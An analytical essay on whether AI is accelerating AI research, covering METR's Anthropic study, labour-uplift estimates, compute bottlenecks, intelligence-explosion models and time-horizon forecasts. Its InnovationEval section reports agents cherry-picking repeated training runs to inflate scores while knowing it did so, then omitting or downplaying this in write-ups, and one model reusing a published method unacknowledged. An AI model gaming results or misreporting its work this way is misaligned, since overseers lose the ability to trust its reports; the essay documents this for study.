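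The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't see the analysis behind that finding either.

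METR stated where redactions affected its conclusions and disclosed problems with the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. These disclosures are a reason to take METR's judgement seriously, but the published evidence is good support only for some acceleration at Anthropic. It is much weaker support for the 80% figure, which readers mostly have to take on trust.

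An earlier disagreement shows how much the private evidence can matter. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

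### How doubled progress could mean a tenfold labour uplift

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up researchers' work. An uplift of ten helps a company as much as giving its researchers ten working days in each calendar day. This would help more than hiring ten times as many people, because a large team can't divide up every problem and loses time on coordination. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this measure serial labour acceleration and stresses that it covers everything researchers do, including meetings and thinking.

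Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, the labour uplift must be much larger than twofold. Cotra uses three steps to estimate that uplift at roughly tenfold.

1. **Software has to make up for training compute.** If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply all the extra progress. Suppose each used to improve threefold a year, so that effective compute grew ninefold. Twice that pace is 81-fold a year. Training compute still only triples, so software has to improve 27-fold, which is three times its old pace because 27 = 3 × 3 × 3. Cotra thinks software would need to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
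2. **Labour has to make up for experiments.** Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so that the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
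3. **Ideas get harder to find.** Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to compensate, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months at that pace, Cotra guesses that it needs to be about ten.

Cotra calls this very uncertain, and small changes to the starting figure have large effects. Assuming compute and software contributed equally before, the first two steps give an uplift of about 2.6 if progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the low end of what METR would find unsurprising, and 25 if it is three times as fast.

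The second step also depends on how much labour matters. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a slightly different formula, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. This lowers Cotra's range of 4–9 to about 3.5–7.4. The assumption about experiment compute can change the answer more than this change of formula does.

### What code and surveys suggest about the uplift

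Another way to estimate the uplift is from how much code researchers write. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR researcher Kwa (2026) worked out what the figure would imply, noting that others at METR disagree.

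If researchers produce eight times as much code with AI, used to spend half their time coding, and get no other help from AI, Kwa's simplest formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The uplift stays close to three whether or not researchers can easily substitute code for other kinds of work. If they can't, they should move much of their time away from coding once AI speeds it up, so AI would have to make them more than 20 times as fast at coding for them to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute for other work, they should spend nearly all their time coding, so a speed-up of about four would be enough.

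The quality of the code matters more, because some of it may be longer than necessary or barely useful, such as a web page for viewing experiments that nobody would have bothered to build by hand. In METR's early trial of AI tools, developers' code was perhaps 1.8 times as long when they could use AI. Allowing for that, and for AI helping less with important code, Kwa gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. But AI probably also helps with some work besides coding, and Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of about 3.5 would double the pace of research.

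That estimate covers spring, and Anthropic's models have improved since. Cotra's figure could also be right, but only if the uplift quadrupled in about five months, which would be very fast.

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls in October, they reported through emoji reactions that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treats this result as very loose evidence. An earlier staff survey, in March, gave a median of fourfold. Redwood Research thought this was very unlikely to be their true labour uplift.

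These answers are probably too high. In METR's early trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Their inexperience with AI explains part of that error, so it is less likely at Anthropic now. People may also report how much faster they do tasks that suit AI and forget the rest of their work. In a broader survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work.

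Surveys at AI companies have also had problems. An Anthropic report from February used a staff survey as evidence that the company's models could not automate research. METR reviewed the report and criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

### Tadepalli on compute for experiments

Karthik Tadepalli at first accepted METR's conclusions and published an explainer that largely supported them. Two weeks later he had changed his mind, mainly because METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments.

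Tadepalli argues that Anthropic has almost certainly increased its experiment compute faster than before, because doing so makes sense when researchers become more productive. A researcher who can test ten ideas a week instead of three needs more chips. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

This greatly reduces the labour uplift that the doubling requires. Suppose software has to improve 2.5 times as fast, and set aside the fact that ideas get harder to find. Greenblatt's formula gives:

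| Experiment compute, compared with its trend | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|
| On trend | 5.3 times |
| Twice the trend | 3.0 times |
| Three times the trend | 2.2 times |

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once experiment compute has grown in proportion to the uplift.

Anthropic had the money to do this. Before METR's study, Todd estimated that the company's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI, and noted that more revenue pays for more compute. So experiment compute may have grown quickly for reasons largely unrelated to AI's help with research.

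Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an effect of AI. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, METR could reasonably attribute some of the extra results to AI. Forecasts still need to separate the effect of better models from the effect of more chips, because a company can give every researcher a better model within a day but may wait years for new data centres. Anthropic could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing how fast its experiment compute has grown.

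### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

Tadepalli's second objection is that a very large uplift would imply things hardly anyone would accept. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best models.

The figure for compute follows from Greenblatt's formula. A sevenfold uplift makes research 7^0.55, or about 2.9, times as fast. Losing 91% of the compute multiplies research speed by 0.09^0.45, or about 0.34, which almost exactly cancels the gain. The figure for staff is even higher because adding researchers helps less than speeding them up by the same factor. Tadepalli's result is consistent with needing 49 times as many researchers to match a sevenfold speed-up.

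When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. Both answers imply a labour uplift of about 1.3, which Tadepalli estimates would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. He expects the true uplift was slightly higher.

This is a better question than asking people how much faster they feel, because it makes them compare AI with something else they value. But the answers measure only what the newest models add to GPT-5.2, which was already a capable coding model. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total uplift would be about 2. GPT-5.2 came out after METR's comparison period ended, so the uplift Cotra was estimating includes at least some of its effect. Researchers might also be reluctant to say they would trade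 away their colleagues, and OpenAI may get less from AI than Anthropic does.

Google DeepMind's recovery is another reason for doubt. Tadepalli had dismissed the company as a contender because he assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models and would pull further ahead. But its newest Gemini models are competitive, which should not have happened if better internal models were decisive. The company may have caught up through more compute or good decisions, though, and outsiders don't know how strong its internal models are.

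The estimates of labour uplift differ so much partly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | Who and when | Uplift | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | OpenAI, autumn 2026 | 1.3, compared with GPT-5.2 | What researchers would trade |
| Kwa | Anthropic, spring 2026 | about 2.5 | Amount of code |
| Staff survey | Anthropic, March 2026 | 4 | Self-reports |
| Cotra | Anthropic, October 2026 | about 10 | METR's doubling of progress |
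| Slack polls | Anthropic, October 2026 | 12 | Self-reports |

Cotra's estimate matches the Slack polls, but this only weakly supports either, because the estimate depends on an unverified assumption about experiment compute and the polls are a poor measure. An uplift of about 3x at Anthropic seems easier to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. It is a little above Kwa's estimate for the spring, and it would be roughly enough to double progress if experiment compute was also well above its trend.

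### How much research work AI completes

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. At that time, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this figure measures how long the agents run, not how much they discover.

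A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, measured how often the agents succeeded. In October they completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000.

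These rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as the models improve, and overstates it if they have learned which tasks to keep for themselves. The low score on serving code also shows that checkable tasks can be hard. A computer can measure whether such code is fast and gives the right output, but the code also has to fit into a large and complicated system.

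An agent that fails more than half the time can still save work. Suppose a researcher has ten tasks that would each take three hours, or 30 hours in total. An agent completes 4.6 of them, which saves about 14 hours. If briefing the agent and checking its result takes the researcher half an hour per task, or 5 hours in total, the whole job takes about 21 hours instead of 30, an uplift of about 1.4 on this work. If briefing and checking takes an hour and a half per task, the job takes about 31 hours, slightly longer than without the agent.

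Anthropic's figures show similarly rapid improvement. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software. In May it succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

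AI can write most of the code without leading the research. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead research there by mid-2027. This implies that people still lead it now, which fits METR's finding that AI can't yet contribute much to the most important parts of training without people.

### Whether AI can invent a new training method

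Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI can do AI research without human help. An agent has to invent a training method that works about as well as one human researchers recently published, without seeing their paper. It has to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on the first version of the test. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model uses its earlier mistakes to teach itself. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on, but had no internet access.

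Fable 5's method did not improve on the existing method. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower and seems to be copied from earlier ones. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of time and left out changes that broke the rules, that figure fell to 15%.

Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the good ones. This can make a useless method look successful. If a method's true score is 50 and chance typically moves each run by a point, the best of ten runs will average about 51.5. Both agents' reasoning showed that they knew picking the best runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company using these agents would therefore have to check every result carefully, which would take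 up some of the time they save.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they didn't have to come up with the idea, but they still fell short. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out research ideas, not just finding them.

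Owen answers the question in the longer report's title with "No". The evidence is still narrow because it comes from one invention and a few models. The comparison is also demanding, because papers mostly report the ideas that worked. A human team that started with the same existing method and computing time might fail too. Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have.

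A second test, which *Nature* reported in August, had a similar result. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton gave a system based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. The researchers who wrote the papers scored its work 2 out of 6 on one question and 1 out of 6 on the other. The system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and noticed some of its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, judged its own work too leniently and left much of its time and credit unused. Some other researchers thought a stricter harness would solve part of the problem.

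### How AI can speed up research it can't do alone

METR measured the progress of a company in which people and AI work together, whereas InnovationEval measures AI working alone. AI can greatly speed up the company's progress and still fail on its own, as long as people supply what it lacks.

For example, a researcher might need 4 hours to choose an idea and interpret the result, and 12 hours to write the code that tests it, which allows 2.5 ideas in a 40-hour week. If an agent writes the code and the researcher spends only an hour directing and checking it, each idea takes 5 hours and the researcher can test 8 a week. The labour uplift is 3.2, even though the researcher still chooses every idea and interprets every result. One of Anthropic's researchers described something similar to METR, saying that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more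 of them.

The researcher's 8 ideas also need 3.2 times as much computing power as the original 2.5. If the company doesn't provide it, some experiments have to wait or run at a smaller scale, and by Greenblatt's formula research goes only about 1.9 times as fast. If the company does provide it, research goes 3.2 times as fast, and METR and Tadepalli could give AI different shares of the credit for the same result.

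OpenAI's figures are also consistent with this. Agents that complete 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another can save a researcher a lot of time on the first and little on the second, so the second limits further gains. If AI instantly did everything except the 4 hours of choosing and interpreting, the researcher could still test only 10 ideas a week, and the uplift could not exceed fourfold. To go beyond that, AI would have to help choose ideas and interpret results, which is where agents did badly in both InnovationEval and Kapoor's test.

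A tenfold uplift at Anthropic is therefore hard to explain unless its researchers used to spend at least 90% of their time on work that AI now does almost instantly, or AI also makes them much faster at judging ideas. The company's unreleased models may be better at this than the ones Epoch AI tested, and Fable 5 and Sol were months old when METR finished its study. Epoch AI plans to repeat InnovationEval with other inventions. If new models begin to match human methods they have never seen, AI will have started to take over the part of research that now limits how much it can speed up the rest.

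## Whether automated AI research would lead to superintelligence

Even if AI took over the rest of research too, and a company had a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), superintelligence would depend on whether the AI's improvements to itself kept progress fast and whether that progress spread from AI research to law, medicine and other cognitive work. Either could happen without the other. A company might double the efficiency of its software every week and still have a model that is bad at negotiating, or it might have a model that can learn any job but improves only as fast as new chips arrive.

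### The standard model of self-reinforcing progress

The usual model comes from the economics of growth. If *S* is the efficiency of AI software and *R* is research effort, then:

growth rate of *S* = constant × *R*^*λ* × *S*^(−*β*)

The exponent *λ* describes how much extra research effort speeds up progress at any one time. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". With *λ* = 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With *β* = 0.5 and constant effort, progress slows by 29% each time *S* doubles.

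While people do the research, *R* grows mainly through hiring. Once AI does all of it, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *S*. The growth rate of *S* is then proportional to *S*^(*λ* − *β*), and progress accelerates only if *λ*/*β* is greater than 1. Eth and Davidson call this ratio the returns to software research, or *r*, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

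With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, *r* is 1.2. Each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, so progress gets about 7% faster. With *β* = 0.75, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling slows progress by about 10%. After ten doublings, software improves twice as fast as at the start if *β* is 0.5 and about a third as fast if *β* is 0.75.

Progress can still be very fast when *r* is below 1, because automation may bring a large initial jump in research effort. Suppose software has been getting ten times as efficient each year, and AI then takes over the research and supplies 100 times as much effort as people did. If the speed of progress scales with effort to the power of 0.6, progress starts about 16 times as fast, since 100^0.6 is about 16.

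| Gain in software efficiency | Time at the old pace | Time if *r* = 0.8 | Time if *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 year | 4 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 1,000 times | 3 years | 4 months | 7 weeks |
| 1 million times | 6 years | 15 months | 2.5 months |
| 10 billion times | 10 years | 5.6 years | 3 months |

Even with *r* at 0.8, the company would come close to the six years of progress in one year that Patel predicts. The value of *r* matters much more after that. With *r* at 1.2, the formula makes software infinitely efficient after a little over three months, so it must stop being accurate before then. Both examples assume that the company has enough computing power to use all this extra effort.

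### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software efficiency and research effort have grown. If software efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, *r* would be about 1.5. Anson Ho reports in an essay for Epoch AI that the published estimates are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1.

These estimates may be too low because, as Eth and Davidson pointed out, they assume that software efficiency only tripled each year. Ho's best guess is that it grew tenfold, and he thinks that using this figure would raise the estimates several-fold. Scaling them by the ratio of growth rates would only about double them, because a tenfold gain contains 2.1 times as many doublings as a threefold one. Even this would raise an estimate of 0.6 to about 1.3.

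These estimates may also be too high. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that they come from years when companies were also using much more computing power, so some gains that look like the result of research may have depended on larger training runs. If half the doublings in an estimate of 1.5 came from larger training runs, the true value would be 0.75. Ho thinks existing estimates could be drastically too high for this reason.

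Another problem is that the estimates measure the cost of training a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running the model. A method that halves the training cost but leaves the running cost unchanged doesn't let the company run more researchers, although the company could use the savings to train a better model. Nobody knows whether research has improved the two kinds of efficiency at similar rates.

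The AI Futures Project instead looks at how quickly AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill it calls research taste. In *AI 2027*, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed took about 30% less time than the one before. In the median case of the group's December 2025 model, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only research taste improved. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and 17% of simulations were at least as aggressive as *AI 2027*. The results changed mainly because the group lowered its estimate of how fast research taste improves, which it based on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures.

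### Whether limited compute breaks the loop

The model treats research effort as a single quantity, but research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how well one can replace the other. The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and compute stays fixed, if the two start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
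|---|---|---|
| *σ* = 2 | 4.3 times the effort | 266 times |
| *σ* = 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| *σ* = 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| *σ* = 0 | no change | no change |

When *σ* is 1, effort grows with the square root of labour, which halves *r*. In the example, *r* falls from 1.2 to 0.6, and progress slows down instead of speeding up. When *σ* is 0.5, effort can never more than double, however many AI researchers the company runs. In the same example, the first tenfold gain would take about 15 months instead of three weeks. That is slower than the old pace, which relied on a growing supply of chips.

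*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated *σ* for AI companies using two models, with nearly opposite results. Labour and compute are strong substitutes in the baseline model, but *σ* is close to zero in the model that accounts for the growing cost of experiments on the largest AI models. The data on research compute and wages are limited, so neither result is strong evidence by itself. The difference between them does show that the most important question is whether researchers have to test their ideas at the largest scale.

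Some important ideas probably need large experiments. Ho suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of time, although the idea became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. He quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that AI researchers might get around this by getting better at using small experiments to predict the results of large ones, or by working on approaches that need less compute. Better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a company can run ten times as many experiments on models as good as last year's best. But this doesn't help if testing an idea takes most of the company's chips, because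 the company can still run only one such test at a time. Ho adds that improving data may depend less on scale, so a company might make very rapid progress just by building better practice tasks.

Ho still expects compute to be a serious limit. He gives only about a 15% chance that software will become 100,000 times as efficient in a year, a slightly smaller gain than in the first year of the example where *r* is 0.8.

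The supply of compute can also grow. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's model, with Eli Lifland's settings, gave a 43% chance that superintelligence by the group's demanding definition (ASI) would arrive within three years of an automated coder. Lifland raised this to 60%, mainly because the model left out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He raised the one-year chance only from 26% to 30%. Automated research could therefore still lead to superintelligence if the software loop fails, but the pace would depend partly on how fast people and robots can build factories.

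### Work that more researchers can't speed up

The standard model also assumes that a company can always go faster by adding researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. Even an unlimited number of today's engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over.

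AI research also has steps that must happen in order, which limits how much adding researchers can speed it up. Each step of a training run depends on the one before it, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. If each experiment takes two weeks, a company can complete 26 rounds of experiments a year, whether it has a thousand AI researchers or a billion. It can run more experiments in each round, but only if the researchers can think of useful ones that don't duplicate each other.

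Faster chips and better ways to coordinate agents would raise this limit. In Trammell's model, what happens depends on how quickly they do so:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds.
- If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology they are improving, progress still accelerates without end, but less quickly.
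- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it keep accelerating.

An *r* above 1 would therefore no longer be enough to show that progress will take off, but an *r* below 1 would still rule out an explosion if inputs stayed fixed.

Automated researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the others know and share their results without any training. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell thinks a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Few people have studied when adding more agents stops helping. Trammell suggests testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train.

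A company can also make its AI researchers more capable instead of running more of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two approaches separately. Greater efficiency gives a company more AI research for the same computing power, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If people must still do 20% of the work, research can go at most five times as fast, however efficient the AI becomes. A more capable model that cuts that share to 10% raises the limit to ten times. Large numbers of AI researchers are therefore much less valuable until they can do nearly all of the work.

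### From AI research to other work

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) must match the best lawyers, teachers and managers as well as the best AI researchers. In the AI Futures Project's model, TED-AI is a later milestone on the same path as SAR. Tadepalli objects that many people with long timelines dispute the step from SAR to TED-AI because they expect AI to need data from outside AI research. The model also assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland lengthened his forecast partly because good data might be harder to get than this assumption implies.

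The test for TED-AI makes the step somewhat easier than it sounds, because the AI gets three months of preparation to learn the jobs it has to automate. If 10,000 copies practised a job for 90 days, they would gain 900,000 days of experience, or about 3,600 working years. An AI video editor whose client responded every day could also go through about 90 rounds of feedback.

This wouldn't work as well for a job in which results take a year to appear, such as deciding which products a company should develop. Ten thousand copies could make 10,000 decisions, but none of them would see the results before the three months ended. Old records might help, but they show only the results of decisions people actually made. AI research has a similar problem, since adding researchers doesn't make a two-week experiment finish sooner.

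In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Daniel Kokotajlo describes how AI could reach general ability despite its current weaknesses. He finds it especially plausible that AI could be held back by needing too many examples and being unable to keep learning on the job. But he thinks a company might automate AI research without fixing either weakness. It could pool the experience of all its deployed agents, update their weights regularly, quickly build new practice tasks, and let the agents keep enormous sets of notes. The automated researchers could then look for better ways for AI to learn.

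This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI must learn as people do before it can speed up its own development. It is less convincing about what happens afterwards, because a better learning method still needs something to learn from. Reed asks how good AI would be at programming if companies had today's researchers and chips but the internet had never existed. He guesses that progress would have been painful and required tens of billions of hours of human work. He thinks companies are in roughly this position for most jobs.

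Reed also describes spending weeks planning for *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about twelve hours, and finding the plan useless within about five minutes. He expects an AI that has improved itself in isolation to have similar trouble in the real world. But a strong player would also plan badly before their first game and then adapt. The comparison is a good argument that superintelligence needs contact with the world, but it doesn't show how much.

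Kokotajlo's route includes some of that contact, since it relies partly on experience from deployed agents. A company whose agents work for many customers can learn from outside its own data centre, at least if the customers share what the agents learn. Patel's argument that learning methods apply widely is also most convincing when a company has plenty of such experience. The main disagreement is then about how many fields can supply useful feedback quickly.

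### What Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about

Ege Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in November 2026. Erdil told Patel that they differ mainly in how much they believe in a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI has a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed real-world data but keeps finding far more efficient ways to use them. This loop continues through many orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, perhaps producing ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to call this likely.

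Kokotajlo replied that companies seem close to fully automating AI research and that progress will probably accelerate a lot once they do, though he is not certain. He expects weaknesses such as the need for too much data to "melt away relatively quickly", leaving AI that can learn from all kinds of experience.

Erdil is right that the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in the scenario he describes. In the examples above, ten years of progress takes three months if *r* is 1.2 and more than five years if it is 0.8, and the published estimates aren't precise enough to distinguish between these values. Compute limits could slow progress even more. One of the methods behind the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts, a simple model by Davidson, predicts superintelligence in around a year, but Lifland and colleagues note that this is conditional on a software-only singularity. The prediction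 therefore doesn't address Erdil's objection.

However, Kokotajlo could be right about superintelligence without such an extreme scenario. With *r* at 0.8 and enough compute, automation would still produce six years of progress in about 15 months. If that were enough to reach TED-AI, a later slowdown in the loop wouldn't matter. Erdil's doubts about a singularity count against an early date only if superintelligence is far beyond a SAR, or if a shortage of compute prevents even this shorter burst.

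Without a software-only singularity, further progress would depend more on new chips and real-world data, which helps explain why Erdil expects full automation much later. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu also argued that AGI was another three decades away and that even reasoning models lacked the intelligence of animals.

Erdil has also told Epoch AI that some of his 2023 predictions were too conservative and that AI progressed faster in mathematics than he expected. This is a reason to be cautious about his views on checkable work, but less so about his views on jobs with slow or unreliable feedback. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he trusted the AI Futures Project's model less to predict what happens after automation than to predict when it will arrive. He thought that disagreements about how to model the period after automation mattered more than any evidence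 likely to appear in 2026.

### Which answers depend on whether current gains are general

Some limits on automated research would apply however well AI reasons. Ideas would still get harder to find, companies would have a limited number of chips, and training runs would take time. An AI with good general reasoning might choose better experiments and so need fewer of them, but it would still have to wait for the results. Evidence that models are becoming more general should therefore only modestly change estimates of how long the loop of AI improving AI would last.

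Whether people expect AI to take over all of AI research should depend partly on where recent gains came from. If they came mostly from practice on tasks whose answers can be checked, people may have to make the hard judgements for longer, which could limit how much research speeds up. But companies might be able to train research judgement too. For example, a model could predict the results of thousands of experiments before a company runs them, and the company could then check the predictions against the results. That would turn part of research judgement into a checkable task.

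The step from SAR to TED-AI depends most on whether current gains are general or come from targeted practice. If they are general, a SAR should already be good at most other cognitive work and would mainly need to learn the details of each job. If they come from targeted practice, a SAR could be far below expert level in most fields. It would then need either a much better way to learn or enough practice in each field, and fields with slow feedback would take the longest. For example, a person can become a good judge of new products after seeing a few dozen succeed or fail, but an AI that needed thousands of examples would have to wait while many companies launched products and found out whether they sold.

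## How forecasters turn measurements into dates

To put a date on a milestone, a forecaster usually needs to know how good AI is now on some scale, how fast it is improving, and how good it has to become. Measurements can supply the first two, but the third and the choice of scale are mostly matters of judgement.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known scale is the time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

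1. METR pays skilled people to attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's results, with success becoming less likely as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

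The curve is logistic, like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If *H* is the 50% horizon, *t* is the length of a task and *k* is the steepness of the curve, then:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k* × log₂(*H*/*t*)))

A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an invented steepness of 0.6 should complete 65% of 20-hour tasks and 35% of 80-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only about 8 hours, so it can do tasks that take a week of work if 50% reliability is enough, but only about a day of work if it has to be 80% reliable.

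A 40-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 40 hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend.

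| Models released | Doubling time with the original tasks | Doubling time with the revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days* |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

\* Uses the original estimates for models from before 2023.

The two columns cover mostly the same models, so much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. The new task set lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

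### From a week of work to a year

In November 2026 METR published new measurements with longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

If a working week is 40 hours and a working year is 2,000, the horizon has to grow 50-fold to go from a week to a year, which takes 5.6 doublings. The table counts from September 2026, when ARC Prize tested Astra.

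| Doubling time | Date when the horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 89 days | Early 2028 |
| 3.6 months | Late spring 2028 |
| 131 days | Autumn 2028 |
| 7 months | End of 2029 |

The starting point has a fairly small effect on the forecast date. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Starting from there moves the date about a month earlier if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and about five months later if it is seven months.

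The target matters more. On the invented curve above, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at the recent pace. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder (AC) would need from three years to one year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

Forecasters also disagree about whether the doubling time will stay constant. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. Some forecasters still expect each doubling to take less time than the last. If the first takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less, ten doublings take about 26 months, compared with 40 at a constant pace. The horizon would then become infinite after 40 months.

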